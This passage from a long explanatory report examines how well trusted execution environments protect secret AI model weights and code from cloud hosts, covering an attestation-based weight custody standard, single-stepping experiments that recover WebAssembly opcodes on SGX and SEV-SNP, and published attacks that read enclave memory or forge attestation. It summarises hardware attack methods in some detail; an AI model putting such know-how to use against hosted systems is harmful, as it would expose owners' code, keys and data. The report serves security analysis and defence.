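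In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard for this kind of arrangement, the Weight Custody Manifest. The company's chief platform officer told Pogorelec (2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*) that the standard "protects the model from the customer". The model's owner signs a set of conditions that the customer's infrastructure must meet. The protected workload then asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, and the processor (and the graphics processor, if the conditions require it) signs a report that ties together the challenge, the workload's measurement and a key for receiving secrets. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates have not been revoked and the report is fresh. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key so that only that workload can decrypt it.

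The owner can withdraw access later by having the broker refuse further key requests. A running enclave keeps any key it already has, so withdrawal takes full effect only if the approved program regularly requests the key again and stops when the broker refuses.

OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. Passing them shows only that the protocol's logic works as written, so an owner who wants to rely on the standard has to test it on the machines they plan to use.

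The standard is a developer preview, but further development of the protocol will not enable the broker to distinguish a report signed by a genuine chip from one signed with a key extracted from such a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers readers to the research on physical attacks. If the car-repair company licensed its model to the insurer to run in the insurer's own building, the manifest would stop a curious administrator from copying the weights file and decrypting it elsewhere, but it would not stop an insurer willing to open the machine and extract the signing key.

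## Native code or interpreted code: how much each reveals

After the secret code reaches the right enclave, it must run there while the host watches. The owner can send it as native code, which the processor runs directly, or as bytecode, which needs a runtime. Several suppliers of enclave software chose WebAssembly, a bytecode originally designed for web browsers. Programmers can compile more than 40 languages to it, and its small runtimes leave the owner with less software to trust.

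Puddu and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared how much native and interpreted code reveal. They compiled a program to WebAssembly, then compiled the WebAssembly to x86, the native instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. One enclave ran the x86 version, and the other ran the WebAssembly version on the WebAssembly Micro Runtime (WAMR). Because the program was the same, any difference in leakage had to come from how the enclaves ran it. They added a second runtime, wasmi, in the version published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

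### What the host observes about one instruction

Much of what a host records by single-stepping an enclave describes the data and reveals little about the operation. An addition and a subtraction can both read from the same page, for instance. Puddu and colleagues therefore kept only four features:

- how long the instruction took, in steps of 10 clock cycles (a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, well under a billionth of a second)
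- whether it read from memory, wrote to memory or did neither
- whether it used the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary values
- whether it changed the control flow, which means that it jumped to another part of the program instead of continuing with the next instruction

They left out observations of the processor's cache because the host only needs to know that an instruction used memory, and the page tables already reveal that without noise.

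Puddu and colleagues made two assumptions that favor the host. They assumed that it can time an instruction to within 10 cycles from a single run, whereas published timing attacks usually have a resolution of 40 to 100 cycles and need thousands of measurements of the same instruction to reach it. They also assumed that the host notices every jump. A real host reliably notices a jump that lands on another page. The processor's log of recent branches could reveal others, but the researchers acknowledge that this log is hard to use when the host doesn't know where in the code the jumps are. Their figures for native code are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate what a host learns from these four features.

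### Candidate sets

The four features rarely identify a single instruction, so the researchers measured the remaining uncertainty with the candidate set, which contains all the instructions that would have produced the same observation. For example, if the host sees that an instruction read from the stack, the set includes the x86 instructions `pop`, which takes the top value off the stack, `mov`, which copies a value, and `add`, which can take one of its numbers from memory. It excludes `push`, which always writes to the stack. If the set contains only one instruction, the host has identified it.

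An instruction belongs to a candidate set if at least one version of it would produce exactly the recorded features. Some versions of `add` access memory and others don't, so `add` appears in more than one set. Before the host observes anything, every instruction is a candidate, so the host starts with fewer possibilities when the instruction set is small.

Puddu and colleagues treat operations as the same if they differ only in the size or type of their values, so 32-bit and 64-bit addition are a single candidate. When they report that the host has identified an instruction, the host knows the operation but perhaps not the size of the numbers. This seems reasonable, because the size makes little difference to someone trying to understand an algorithm.

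To compare the two forms of code, they worked out the candidate sets for every instruction in each instruction set and calculated the share of instructions in small sets. The result does not depend on the choice of test program, but it ignores how often programs use each instruction, so one that compilers almost never produce counts as much as a very common one.

### Native code

For x86, Puddu and colleagues took the features from a detailed public set of instruction benchmarks for nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, leaving out the instructions that SGX forbids. They found that for a practical attacker, meaning a host that observes the four features, about 80% of the instruction set falls in candidate sets of more than 100 instructions, and over 90% falls in sets of more than 10. Many instructions share the same observation because the four features allow far fewer distinct observations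 than there are x86 instructions.

On AMD's SEV, 1.48% of the instruction set leaks with certainty, because the hypervisor handles those instructions itself and has to know which one it is handling. One example is `CPUID`, which a program uses to find out what the processor can do. These instructions are mostly administrative and unlikely to be the secret part of an algorithm.

The researchers' worked example is a short loop. The program multiplies a running total by a counter, adds one to the counter, and repeats this until the counter reaches a limit. Compiled to x86, the loop has six instructions, and on Intel's Skylake generation of processors they produce these candidate sets:

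| Instruction | What it does | What the host observes | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mov` | Loads the total | A read from the stack | 545 |
| `imul` | Multiplies the total by the counter | No memory access | 581 |
| `mov` | Stores the total | A write to the stack | 86 |
| `inc` | Adds one to the counter | No memory access | 581 |
| `cmp` | Compares the counter with the limit | A read from the stack | 545 |
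| `jl` | Goes back to the start if the counter is below the limit | A jump, with no memory access | 23 |

All six instructions fall in the lowest timing band, 0 to 10 cycles, so timing does not help the host tell them apart. The multiplication and the addition look identical. The jump has the fewest candidates because few x86 instructions change the control flow, but 23 remain.

An opcode is the part of an instruction that specifies which operation to perform. The number of opcode sequences that fit the observations is the product of the six set sizes, 545 × 581 × 86 × 581 × 545 × 23, or about 200 trillion. Watching more rounds of the loop does not reduce this number, because every round produces the same six observations.

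### How much a stronger attacker could learn

Because attackers tend to get better at measuring, Puddu and colleagues also estimated the most that native code could leak. They assumed an idealised attacker, far more capable than any real one, who knows exactly how many cycles each instruction takes, which of the processor's functional units (the circuits that do arithmetic, access memory and so on) it uses, and in what order. Researchers collect data this detailed by running an instruction outside an enclave, surrounded by other instructions of their choice, but a host cannot insert instructions into a program inside an enclave.

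Even the idealised attacker identifies at most about 10% of the instruction set, and about half of it remains in candidate sets of ten or more. In 2022 the researchers concluded that extracting unknown native code "can be considered out of reach even for an ideal attacker". That seems a little too strong, because the other half of the instruction set falls in sets of fewer than ten, and an expert could often guess the right instruction from its context. *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments*, the 2023 doctoral thesis by the study's first author, Puddu, makes the more cautious claim, well supported by the data, that native code leaks significantly less than interpreted code.

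Some real hosts can observe performance counters as well as the four features. These registers count events inside the processor, such as branches or divisions. Puddu and colleagues gave only the idealised attacker access to them, because they believed that both SGX and SEV blocked them. SGX does block them, but in *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues analysed 335 kinds of event on AMD's SEV-SNP and found that the hypervisor could observe 228 of them while a confidential virtual machine was running. The hypervisor could read the counters after each instruction by single-stepping the machine.

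Gast and colleagues used the counters to extract a full encryption key in less than eight minutes. They matched their observations against a program they already had, so the attack does not show that a host can recover unknown code this way. Still, the number of branches or divisions an instruction causes is strong evidence of what the instruction is. On SEV-SNP processors without the Zen 5 protection for the counters, the candidate sets are probably smaller than the four features suggest, but the study did not measure by how much.

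The analysis also leaves out power consumption. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *PWRLEAK* that, on the original version of SEV, an `imul` used about three times as much power as an `inc`. In the loop example, both instructions belong to the same set of 581 candidates. The researchers had to run each instruction 100,000 times to measure the difference, because AMD's power-reporting interface takes a reading only once per millisecond. A host that watches a secret program run once cannot repeat its instructions this way.

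Wang and colleagues expected SEV-SNP to be safe from their method. AMD has since published a bulletin on PowerHooK, an attack on SEV-SNP in which researchers replayed parts of the victim's code to amplify the power signal and recovered bytes of an encryption key. AMD says the attack relies on access to the power-reporting interface. PowerHooK recovers data, and nobody seems to have used power readings to reconstruct an unknown program in an enclave. For an owner of native code, the 2022 figures are still best treated as an estimate for four features, and later research may add more.

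### Why interpretation reveals more

When an enclave runs bytecode, the host observes the runtime interpreting the secret program one instruction at a time. The runtime executes many native instructions for each bytecode instruction. A native program can multiply two numbers in a single instruction, but WAMR needs nine for a WebAssembly multiplication because it has to fetch both numbers from its own stack, multiply them, write back the result and find the next instruction. Berthilsson and Gehrmann counted eight for an addition in the version they ran on SEV-SNP.

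The host therefore gets a series of observations for each secret instruction, and the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the length of the series. Suppose the host can see only whether a native instruction read memory, wrote to it or did neither. One instruction then has three possible outcomes, but nine in a row have 3^9, or 19,683. Most of these patterns never occur in practice, but the host has only 172 core WebAssembly instructions to tell apart. The x86 instruction set is 6 to 14 times larger, depending on the processor.

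Each WebAssembly opcode also reveals more than its x86 counterpart. A WebAssembly addition always adds the top two values on the stack. An x86 addition can take its numbers from registers or memory, or add whole lists of numbers at once, so a host that recognises one does not know what the program added.

The most serious problem is that a runtime has to take a different path for each opcode, jumping to the piece of its own code that handles that operation. The owner's program is input data to the runtime, and constant-time programming forbids jumps that depend on secret data. Puddu and colleagues found similar code in Wasmtime and Wasmer, two other popular runtimes, and think any interpreter or compiler available today is likely to have it.

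WAMR's loader first reads the whole file, decodes each instruction and removes those whose effect it can work out in advance. The interpreter then runs what is left. Because the loader processes every instruction, the host can learn even about branches that the inputs never trigger, which native code would not reveal.

A just-in-time compiler, which translates bytecode into native code inside the enclave, has the same weakness. The translated code may leak little when it runs, but the compiler has to read the bytecode first, and the host can observe those reads. The results for native code apply only if the owner compiles the program before sending it, which has drawbacks.

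Puddu and colleagues single-stepped WAMR while it ran the official WebAssembly test suite, which covers the core instruction set well. They narrowed almost 80% of the WebAssembly instruction set to one or two candidates, in both the loader and the interpreter. In the introduction to their paper, they describe around 80% as leaking with complete confidence, which is a slight overstatement because two candidates still leave a choice. Native code leaked much less, and even the idealised attacker identified at most about 10% of its instructions.

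The researchers did this without timings, using only the page that each native instruction came from and whether the instruction read memory, wrote to it or did neither. A host can observe both without noise, so it needs to see the program run only once. Running a secret WebAssembly program a single time and then deleting it therefore gives its owner little protection.

Adding timings helped only a little. WAMR uses nine native instructions for each of the five floating-point operations in one candidate set, and only the fifth instruction differs between operations. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the timings of that instruction, and it picked the right operation about 45% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It was fairly good at recognising the two divisions but could not separate addition, subtraction and multiplication.

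The interpreter's extra leakage on SGX also occurs on SEV-SNP, where Berthilsson and Gehrmann recovered between 67% and 78% of the instructions that their WebAssembly test programs executed.

### The same loop in WebAssembly

The loop from the earlier example has 20 instructions in WebAssembly, because the program has to move each value to and from the stack explicitly. The loader removes 12 of them, which leaves 8 for the interpreter.

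| Instruction | What it does | Times in the loop | Native instructions needed to load it | Candidate set in the loader | Candidate set in the interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `loop`, `end` | Mark the start and end of the loop | 2 | 66 and 67 | 1 | Removed |
| `get.local` | Copies a variable to the stack | 7 | 62 or 63 | 1 | Removed |
| `set.local` | Moves a value from the stack to a variable | 2 | 80 | 1 | Removed |
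| `i32.const` | Puts a constant on the stack | 1 | 55 | 1 | Removed |
| `i32.load` | Reads a number from memory | 2 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| `i32.store` | Writes a number to memory | 1 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| `br_if` | Jumps if a condition is true | 1 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| `local.tee` | Copies a value to a variable and leaves it on the stack | 1 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| `i32.mul`, `i32.add`, `i32.lt_s` | Multiply, add and compare | 3 | 33 each | 4 | 6 |

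The loader and the interpreter together executed 1,474 native instructions for two rounds of the loop. The native version needed 12, so the host gets about 123 times as many observations from the interpreted version.

The host identifies 17 of the 20 instructions by watching the loader. Each of the other three could be any of four opcodes, so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 opcode sequences fit the observations. For the native loop, about 200 trillion sequences fit.

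A host that watched only the interpreter and missed the loading phase would be left with 432 possible sequences for the eight remaining instructions. Watching both phases helps because they reveal different things. The interpreter uses nine native instructions for an addition and nine for a subtraction, with only one differing between the two, so the host cannot tell the operations apart there. The loader uses noticeably different instructions for them, so a host that also watched the loader can tell them apart.

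### What the figures leave out

Both sequence counts weight all the opcodes in a candidate set equally, but compilers use some x86 instructions constantly and others almost never. Puddu points out that a host could recover more native code if it knew which instructions compilers usually produce, or which ones typically end a function, and that the effect still needs evaluating. If only ten instructions in each of the six native sets were realistic, a million sequences would remain instead of 200 trillion, and the host could then discard those that made no sense as a program. The same knowledge would also help with the 64 WebAssembly sequences, but the host has much less left to guess there.

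Recognising a known program is easier than reconstructing an unknown one. If an owner changes a few functions in an open-source program, the host may be able to work out which program it started from. Puddu and colleagues explain that this is harder with native code, because the host would have to know the inputs or have recorded every possible path through the program beforehand. With WebAssembly, the loader generally reads the instructions in the same order whatever the inputs are.

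The counts also leave out operands, the values or locations that an instruction works on. An x86 instruction names the registers it uses, so a host that knew every opcode in the native loop would still have to work out which values the program combined. Puddu and colleagues argue that missing operands matter less in WebAssembly, because most of its instruction types take their inputs from the top of the stack. But programs often use the other types. In the example loop, ten of the 20 instructions name a variable and another contains a constant. The researchers left the recovery of these operands to future work.

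How much protection this gives depends on which part of the program needs to stay secret. The opcodes may be enough to reveal a new sequence of steps. If the secret is a threshold or a set of tuning parameters, the host would know that the program compares a number with something, but not with what. The weights of a neural network do not appear in the opcodes either, so this particular analysis does not reveal them.

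Some enclave software runs Python or JavaScript. Puddu and colleagues expect similar leakage there, because nobody designed the interpreters to hide code, but they did not test this. The car-repair company might well have written its method for combining photographs in Python, with native libraries doing the arithmetic. The host would then probably learn more about the Python code, which contains the secret, than about the libraries, which are public anyway. Until someone measures how much Python leaks, the company would be wise to assume that it leaks about as much as WebAssembly.

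All these figures assume that the enclave's memory protection works. A host that can read the memory can copy the whole program, so it matters little whether the owner sent native code or bytecode.

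## Code recovery experiments on Intel and AMD processors

The figures in the previous section describe whole instruction sets. Puddu and colleagues measured how much of a real program a host can recover on Intel SGX, and Berthilsson and Gehrmann later did the same on AMD SEV-SNP, in December 2025. Both groups ran WebAssembly programs on the WAMR runtime, single-stepped it and needed only one recording of each program.

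### Three programs on Intel SGX

Puddu and colleagues tested a C program that computes various cryptographic functions, part of a chess engine written in Rust, and a Rust program that hashes its input. They first studied WAMR in an enclave they controlled, to learn what the host can observe when each opcode runs. This took about 60 hours of machine time, and a host would probably have to repeat it only if the owner switched to another version of the runtime. They then observed the three programs in an enclave running in production mode, which withholds the debugging information available to developers.

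| Program | Instructions loaded | Identified with certainty during loading | Instructions executed | Time to step through the execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic functions (C) | 9,000 | 46% | 474 million | About 10 hours |
| Chess engine (Rust) | 38,000 | 49% | 431 million | About 10 hours |
| Hash (Rust) | 49,000 | 50% | 62,000 | A couple of seconds |

The loader reads each instruction in the file once, but the interpreter executes an instruction every time a loop repeats it, which is how 9,000 instructions of C code became 474 million.

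During loading, the researchers also narrowed at least 65% of the instructions to three candidates or fewer. From the interpreter alone, they identified about 28% of the executed instructions with certainty. This figure is probably lower partly because the loader removes many easily recognised instructions before the interpreter starts. In the example loop from the previous section, it removed 12 instructions, all of which the host could identify by watching the loader.

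Both figures are well below the "almost 80%" of the instruction set that the researchers had narrowed to one or two candidates, evidently because real programs rely more on instructions that are hard to tell apart. The 46% to 50% range is therefore a better starting point for estimating the risk to a particular program.

For someone with secret code, the figures for loading matter more than those for the interpreter because they cover the whole file. Puddu reports in his thesis that stepping through the loader to collect them took less than five minutes.

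Puddu and colleagues also extracted instructions from programs running on wasmi, so the problem is not peculiar to WAMR.

### Recognising a known library

Puddu and colleagues also tested whether a host can recognise code that it already has, using Go Ethereum, a public program for running part of the Ethereum blockchain. They copied ten of its arithmetic functions into small programs and recorded how WAMR loaded them. They then searched for the same observations in a recording of the whole program being loaded, and found all ten functions. They chose small functions because large ones usually contain a few distinctive instructions, which make them easier to recognise.

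The researchers suggest that a copyright holder could check whether a secret program contains code that the program's owner has no licence to use, if the host cooperates. They also suggest that a host could check whether the program includes a library version with a known vulnerability, which would help it plan a further attack.

Vulnerable libraries are the greater worry for most owners. Some may feel less urgency about updating a library if they think outsiders can't see that they use it. This experiment suggests the host may well be able to see it, so owners should update the libraries in a secret program as promptly as those in a public one.

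The test covered only ten functions from one program on one runtime. The researchers do not report whether their method ever detects functions that are absent, or whether it still works when the owner compiles the library with different settings, which would change many of the instructions.

### Seven modules on AMD SEV-SNP

Berthilsson and Gehrmann tested seven modules (compiled WebAssembly programs). Six came from compiling two programs at three optimisation levels each, a chess engine and a program that encrypts and decrypts data with the AES cipher. A higher level lets the compiler rewrite the code more aggressively to make it faster. The seventh module was a short handwritten program that calculates prime numbers.

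For each native instruction, the researchers recorded which memory pages it read, wrote or executed, and how long it took. From the page accesses, they worked out which pages held the runtime's stack and its table of opcode handlers, the code that carries out each opcode. They then chose the opcode that best matched each stretch of the recording.

| Module | Opcodes extracted | Recovered correctly |
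|---|---|---|
| AES, no optimisation | 1.3 million | 76.7% |
| AES, level 1 | 69,000 | 70.6% |
| AES, level 2 | 44,000 | 67.6% |
| Prime numbers | 214,000 | 78.1% |
| Chess, no optimisation | 8.6 million | 67.4% |
| Chess, level 2 | 1.9 million | 71.4% |
| Chess, level 3 | 126.5 million | 74.1% |

The score counts wrong opcodes, missed opcodes, and extra opcodes that the program never executed. Nearly all the mistakes were wrong opcodes.

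The length of the recording made little difference. The score fell with each optimisation level for AES but rose with each level for chess, so an owner can't expect compiler settings alone to protect the program. The prime-number program scored highest, perhaps because it used only 17 different opcodes, while the chess engine used 47 or 48.

In their conclusion, the researchers give an overall figure of 74.3% across 128 million instructions. Their results add up to 73.7% across 138.6 million, but the difference is too small to matter in practice. The largest chess run supplies more than 90% of the instructions, so the range of 67% to 78% is more informative than the average.

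Timing noise caused some of the errors. The operating system also interrupted the program to do other work. In a test loop of 10 million native instructions, it interrupted 1,953 times, which added about 4.4 million unrelated instructions to the recording. Single-stepping was extremely reliable. In the largest chess run, the host executed more than one instruction at a time only 10 times in 2.8 billion.

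When the researchers matched the recordings without their measure of timing similarity, the score fell by only 8% to 15%. An owner who made every instruction take equally long would therefore still expose most of the opcodes to a host that can observe memory use.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Berthilsson and Gehrmann present their result as a large improvement on the SGX experiment. They compare it with the 50% that Puddu and colleagues reached in the abstract, and with the 28% in the results. The 28% is the closer comparison because it measures executed instructions, as the AMD experiment did, while the 50% comes from loading, where each instruction counts once.

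The two studies counted recovered instructions differently. The SGX study counted an instruction only if a single candidate remained, while the SEV-SNP study counted it if the best guess was right. A best guess can be right even when the host could not have been sure of it, so the same observations produce a higher score under the SEV-SNP rule.

In the example loop, a host that watches only the interpreter identifies four of the eight remaining instructions with certainty, or 50%. Of the rest, one has two candidates and three have six each. If the host picked at random from those candidates, it would get one more instruction right on average, raising its score to about 63% without any new information.

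The host can tell from the SGX results which instructions are certain and which are still undetermined. The AMD results are a complete list, but about a quarter of the entries are wrong, and the researchers do not report a way to tell which ones.

The two groups probably did not use the same interpreter either. In the SGX experiment, WAMR's loader removed many instructions before the interpreter ran. The code shown in the AMD paper is labelled as WAMR's "classic" interpreter, which looks up every opcode in a table. If that interpreter also executes the easily recognised instructions that the loader removed in the SGX experiment, attacks on it would score higher on any processor.

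The studies therefore do not show that SEV-SNP leaks more than SGX. On both platforms, a host recovered a large part of an interpreted program after watching it run once.

Both groups treated variants of the same operation as one, so the share of instructions recovered exactly is lower than either study reports.

### What a list of opcodes tells a reader

A host that has watched WAMR load the C program from the SGX experiment has a list of 9,000 entries in the order they appear in the file. About 4,100 of them identify a single opcode, and at least 1,700 more leave two or three possibilities.

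WebAssembly has separate opcodes for the start and end of loops and conditional blocks. To the extent the host identifies these, the list of recovered opcodes shows how deeply the program's loops are nested, where it branches, and which parts mostly calculate and which mostly move data. An expert who found three nested loops around a multiplication and an addition would suspect that the program multiplies matrices.

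The list leaves out operands, constants, and the names of functions and variables. The reader cannot run it as a program and has to infer the purpose of each part from its operations.

A recording of the interpreter instead lists the instructions in the order they ran. The reader must work out which parts of the list repeat the same loop. But the list also shows how many times each loop ran and which branches the program took for that input, so it can reveal something about the data as well as the code.

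Both groups scored their instruction lists against programs they already had, and neither tested whether anyone could work out an unknown algorithm from such a list. Puddu and colleagues conclude that WebAssembly offers "next to no code confidentiality" against a current attacker. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which identified about half the instructions and no operands. But if the owner's secret is an unusual sequence of steps, the unidentified half may give little protection.

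Some developers have begun running language models on WebAssembly runtimes, and Berthilsson and Gehrmann warn that a host might learn the structure of such a model from the opcodes. They say this would make it easier to reconstruct training data from the model, but they did not test it. The warning matters mainly to owners of models with unpublished architectures.

### Whether the owner would notice

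Single-stepping makes a program very slow. Berthilsson and Gehrmann timed about seven million native instructions, which took 22.2 milliseconds normally and 38.666 seconds under single-stepping. They report a slowdown of 17,405 times, but their measurements give about 1,740, so they seem to have misplaced the decimal point. At that rate, the largest chess run would take more than four hours instead of about nine seconds.

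An owner who measures response times would notice a slowdown of this size in a running service. If the car-repair company normally returned an estimate in half a second, an insurer would wait more than 14 minutes for one during the attack. Berthilsson and Gehrmann call the attack "very detectable" if anyone monitors the system from outside. The monitoring must be outside the host's control because the host can give a false time to a program that relies on its clock.

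I think their assessment is too optimistic for short programs and for loading. The SGX researchers stepped through the hash program in a couple of seconds. Loading took minutes, but owners already expect some delay at start-up, and a host could blame a slow disk or a busy machine. No TEE guarantees that the host will let an enclave run promptly, so a delay does not prove an attack.

Timing also matters because one recording is enough to leak the code. An owner who notices a suspicious delay a day later can stop sending new versions to that host, but cannot take back the one that leaked. An alarm protects the code only if it stops the program while the host is still recording, which for the loader means within a few minutes at most.

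Berthilsson and Gehrmann suggest that a host might avoid the slowdown by recording memory addresses with hardware attached to the machine. They reason that memory accesses reveal much of the program even without timing or single-stepping. However, they collected all their recordings by single-stepping. Their test shows that the attack works without timing data, but not that it works without single-stepping, so an undetectable version is still a conjecture.

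### What the suppliers did after the disclosure

In 2022, Puddu and colleagues warned four suppliers, including Veracruz, which replied that side channels were out of scope. This was consistent with the threat model that Veracruz (2021) had published more than a year earlier. However, that document did not mention that such attacks could expose the customer's program, which is what a customer with secret code most needed to know.

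Two of the four projects have since weakened. On 18 February 2026, an administrator archived everything that Veracruz had published, and nobody maintains it any longer. Profian, the company behind Enarx, is no longer in business, according to a notice on its old home page, *Cloud Security for Data in Use*. Enarx is open source, so others can still develop it, but few do. In October 2026, the *Enarx* page on LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's tracker of open-source projects, showed a health score of 45 out of 100, two active maintainers with the right to approve changes, and a median response time of 40 days.

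An owner who relies on an abandoned runtime has to find and fix any new vulnerabilities themselves, including those that would let a host break into the enclave outright. Anyone still using Veracruz should plan to replace it, and a new customer of Enarx should be prepared to maintain it.

Owners considering Scone or Edgeless should ask what the supplier has changed since 2022. Most usefully, they can ask whether the product interprets or compiles the secret code inside the enclave, because either method exposes the code to the kind of observation that Puddu and colleagues used. A supplier's assurance that the enclave encrypts its memory is not enough, because encryption alone does not prevent that observation.

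### Intel TDX and other runtimes

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on Intel TDX. Researchers have focused on whether a host can observe a TDX machine closely enough to attack it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites two single-stepping studies, *TDXdown* (2024) and *TDXploit*, and other studies that used timing and power consumption.

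Intel's countermeasure in TDX lets the virtual machine run a randomly varying number of instructions after an interrupt, which makes it harder to observe them one at a time, a technique called single-stepping. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on hiding code and data from side channels, reports that nobody had proposed a countermeasure to single-stepping for AMD SEV or for CCA, Arm's equivalent technology. Berthilsson and Gehrmann therefore faced no such obstacle when they used SEV-Step, a public tool for single-stepping AMD's confidential virtual machines. Wilke, who helped them with the tool, demonstrates in a doctoral thesis that SEV-SNP is vulnerable to single-stepping.

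The lack of a TDX experiment is weak evidence that interpreted code is safe there. WAMR takes a different path for each opcode on any processor, and researchers have already found ways past Intel's countermeasure. A TDX customer should assume that the host can recover some of an interpreted program, but cannot reliably estimate how much.

The only evidence about runtimes other than WAMR comes from the wasmi experiment. Berthilsson and Gehrmann expect their method of studying a runtime beforehand to work on other runtimes and TEEs, as long as the host can observe which pages the program uses. The method also assumes that the owner runs an unmodified public version of the runtime, as most customers probably do.

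## Attacks that read protected memory or forge attestation

Native code loses its advantage over bytecode once the host can read the enclave's memory. The host then gets the model weights and the machine instructions, including the operands and constants that single-stepping does not reveal.

The host can also get the code and model without attacking the owner's enclave. The owner's key broker sends the decryption key to any machine that passes attestation, so the host can try to pass with a virtual machine that copies whatever it receives. Some published attacks make a genuine processor report the wrong measurement, so that the malicious virtual machine looks like the owner's program. Others extract the secret key with which a processor signs its reports. This is worse because the attacker can then sign false reports on any computer for as long as owners accept the key.

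### Four flaws in Intel SGX

Researchers have broken SGX's memory protection repeatedly since 2018. After each of the four attacks below, Intel changed its processors' microcode, low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update.

| Attack | What the host could read | Intel's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Enclave data in the processor's fastest cache, including Intel's attestation keys | Microcode that clears the cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and new attestation keys |
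| SGAxe (2020) | Enclave data in the same cache, including attestation keys, on machines with all the updates then available | More microcode and another set of attestation keys |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Old data, including enclave keys, that the chip's interrupt controller returned by mistake | Microcode and an update to the SGX development kit |
| Downfall (2023) | Data from registers that hold several numbers at once, which encryption code uses heavily | Microcode that slows some programs by up to 50% |

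Foreshadow, SGAxe and Downfall exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. It discards the unneeded results, but they leave traces from which an attacker can work out the data. ÆPIC Leak was simpler because the faulty component returned old data directly.

New microcode stops attackers from reading more protected memory but cannot make a leaked key secret again, so Intel also replaced the attestation keys after Foreshadow and SGAxe. Its attestation service marked reports from machines without the update as out of date, but owners who ignored the mark kept trusting machines whose keys an attacker might already have had.

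Daniel Moghimi, who discovered Downfall, reported it to Intel in August 2022, and Intel published the fix a year later, at the upper end of the 6 to 12 months of exposure that the website defuse.ca advises developers to assume. ÆPIC Leak and Downfall both affected third-generation Xeon chips, which Microsoft uses for its SGX machines, so anyone renting one of these machines should check that it has the fixes for both.

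### Software attacks on AMD SEV-SNP

In 2026, researchers published several attacks on SEV-SNP that a host can carry out without opening the machine. In May, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, described how to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD chips derives its attestation keys. In November, two more attacks became public, and The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) gives the conditions and fix dates for both. (EPYC is AMD's line of server processors, and Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are its successive generations. Milan is the Zen 3 version.)

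| Attack | What the host must control | What the researchers obtained | Chips | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device such as a graphics card | A virtual machine's memory, to read and change, and a forged measurement | Tested on one Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135; the team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |
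| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Register contents, including a disk-encryption key, and a limited part of memory | Tested on EPYC processors | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware due to reach server makers in November |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | Hypervisor, BIOS and the firmware stored on the motherboard | The chip's root attestation secret | Tested on the EPYC 7413 (Milan) | AMD plans none for BadFuse |

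*Mior* (2026) attacks the table in which AMD's SEV-SNP records the owner of each block of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. Researchers at ETH Zurich diverted some of those writes to a graphics card's memory. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the protections. The researchers switched on debugging for a virtual machine that had forbidden it, and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts.

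In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The malicious machine's attestation reports then described the harmless software. A car-repair company that checked such a report would find the measurement it expected and send its key to the attacker.

The researchers had to modify the BIOS of their test machine, which is a realistic condition because AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. Mior also worked when ciphertext hiding was turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory.

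Like Mior, *RMPocalypse* (2025) and Fabricked, which AMD disclosed in April 2026, corrupted the ownership table during start-up. *Staleus* (2026) made the security processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory, which let a hypervisor read and write inside a virtual machine that had passed attestation. AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, which exploits a separate flaw. Four such attacks in little more than a year suggest that researchers will find others, so an owner should not assume that the December update is the last one needed.

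Skyfall requires only control of the hypervisor, which a dishonest administrator or an intruder might have without being able to change the BIOS. The hypervisor can deliberately make a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of the machine's saved state in the processor's cache. It can then read that state through a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. According to *SKYFALL*, AMD's earlier fixes for those flaws had left gaps.

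Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They made the test easier than a real attack by changing the machine's software to pause while the key was in the registers. They argue that a real host could instead single-step the machine until the key appeared. This seems plausible, because Berthilsson and Gehrmann's experiment shows that single-stepping works reliably on SEV-SNP.

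If an owner delivers the program and weights on an encrypted disk, a host that steals the disk's key can decrypt both, because it already has the encrypted copy. Skyfall can also read a virtual machine's memory directly, but only at a few fixed positions, so these reads would not give the host a complete copy of the program or its weights.

The fixes reach cloud customers slowly because AMD supplies platform firmware to server makers, who build it into BIOS updates that the cloud company then has to install. An owner whose machines run on Zen 5 should therefore assume that Mior still works on them in early December 2026, unless the cloud company can show otherwise.

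### The root secret of Milan chips

SEV-SNP attestation reports include the version of the firmware that is running. AMD designed its keys to prevent a dishonest host from installing an old version with a known flaw, extracting the signing key and then signing reports that appear to come from the latest version.

Each chip contains a root secret, which it puts through a one-way hash function more times for older firmware versions. In simplified form, version 10 of a component receives the root hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Anyone with the version 11 secret can hash it once more to get the version 10 secret, but nobody can reverse the hash to go from 10 to 11. A host that breaks an old version therefore gets only the keys for that version and earlier ones.

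This protection fails if the host obtains the root itself. Shen and Qin did so in two stages:

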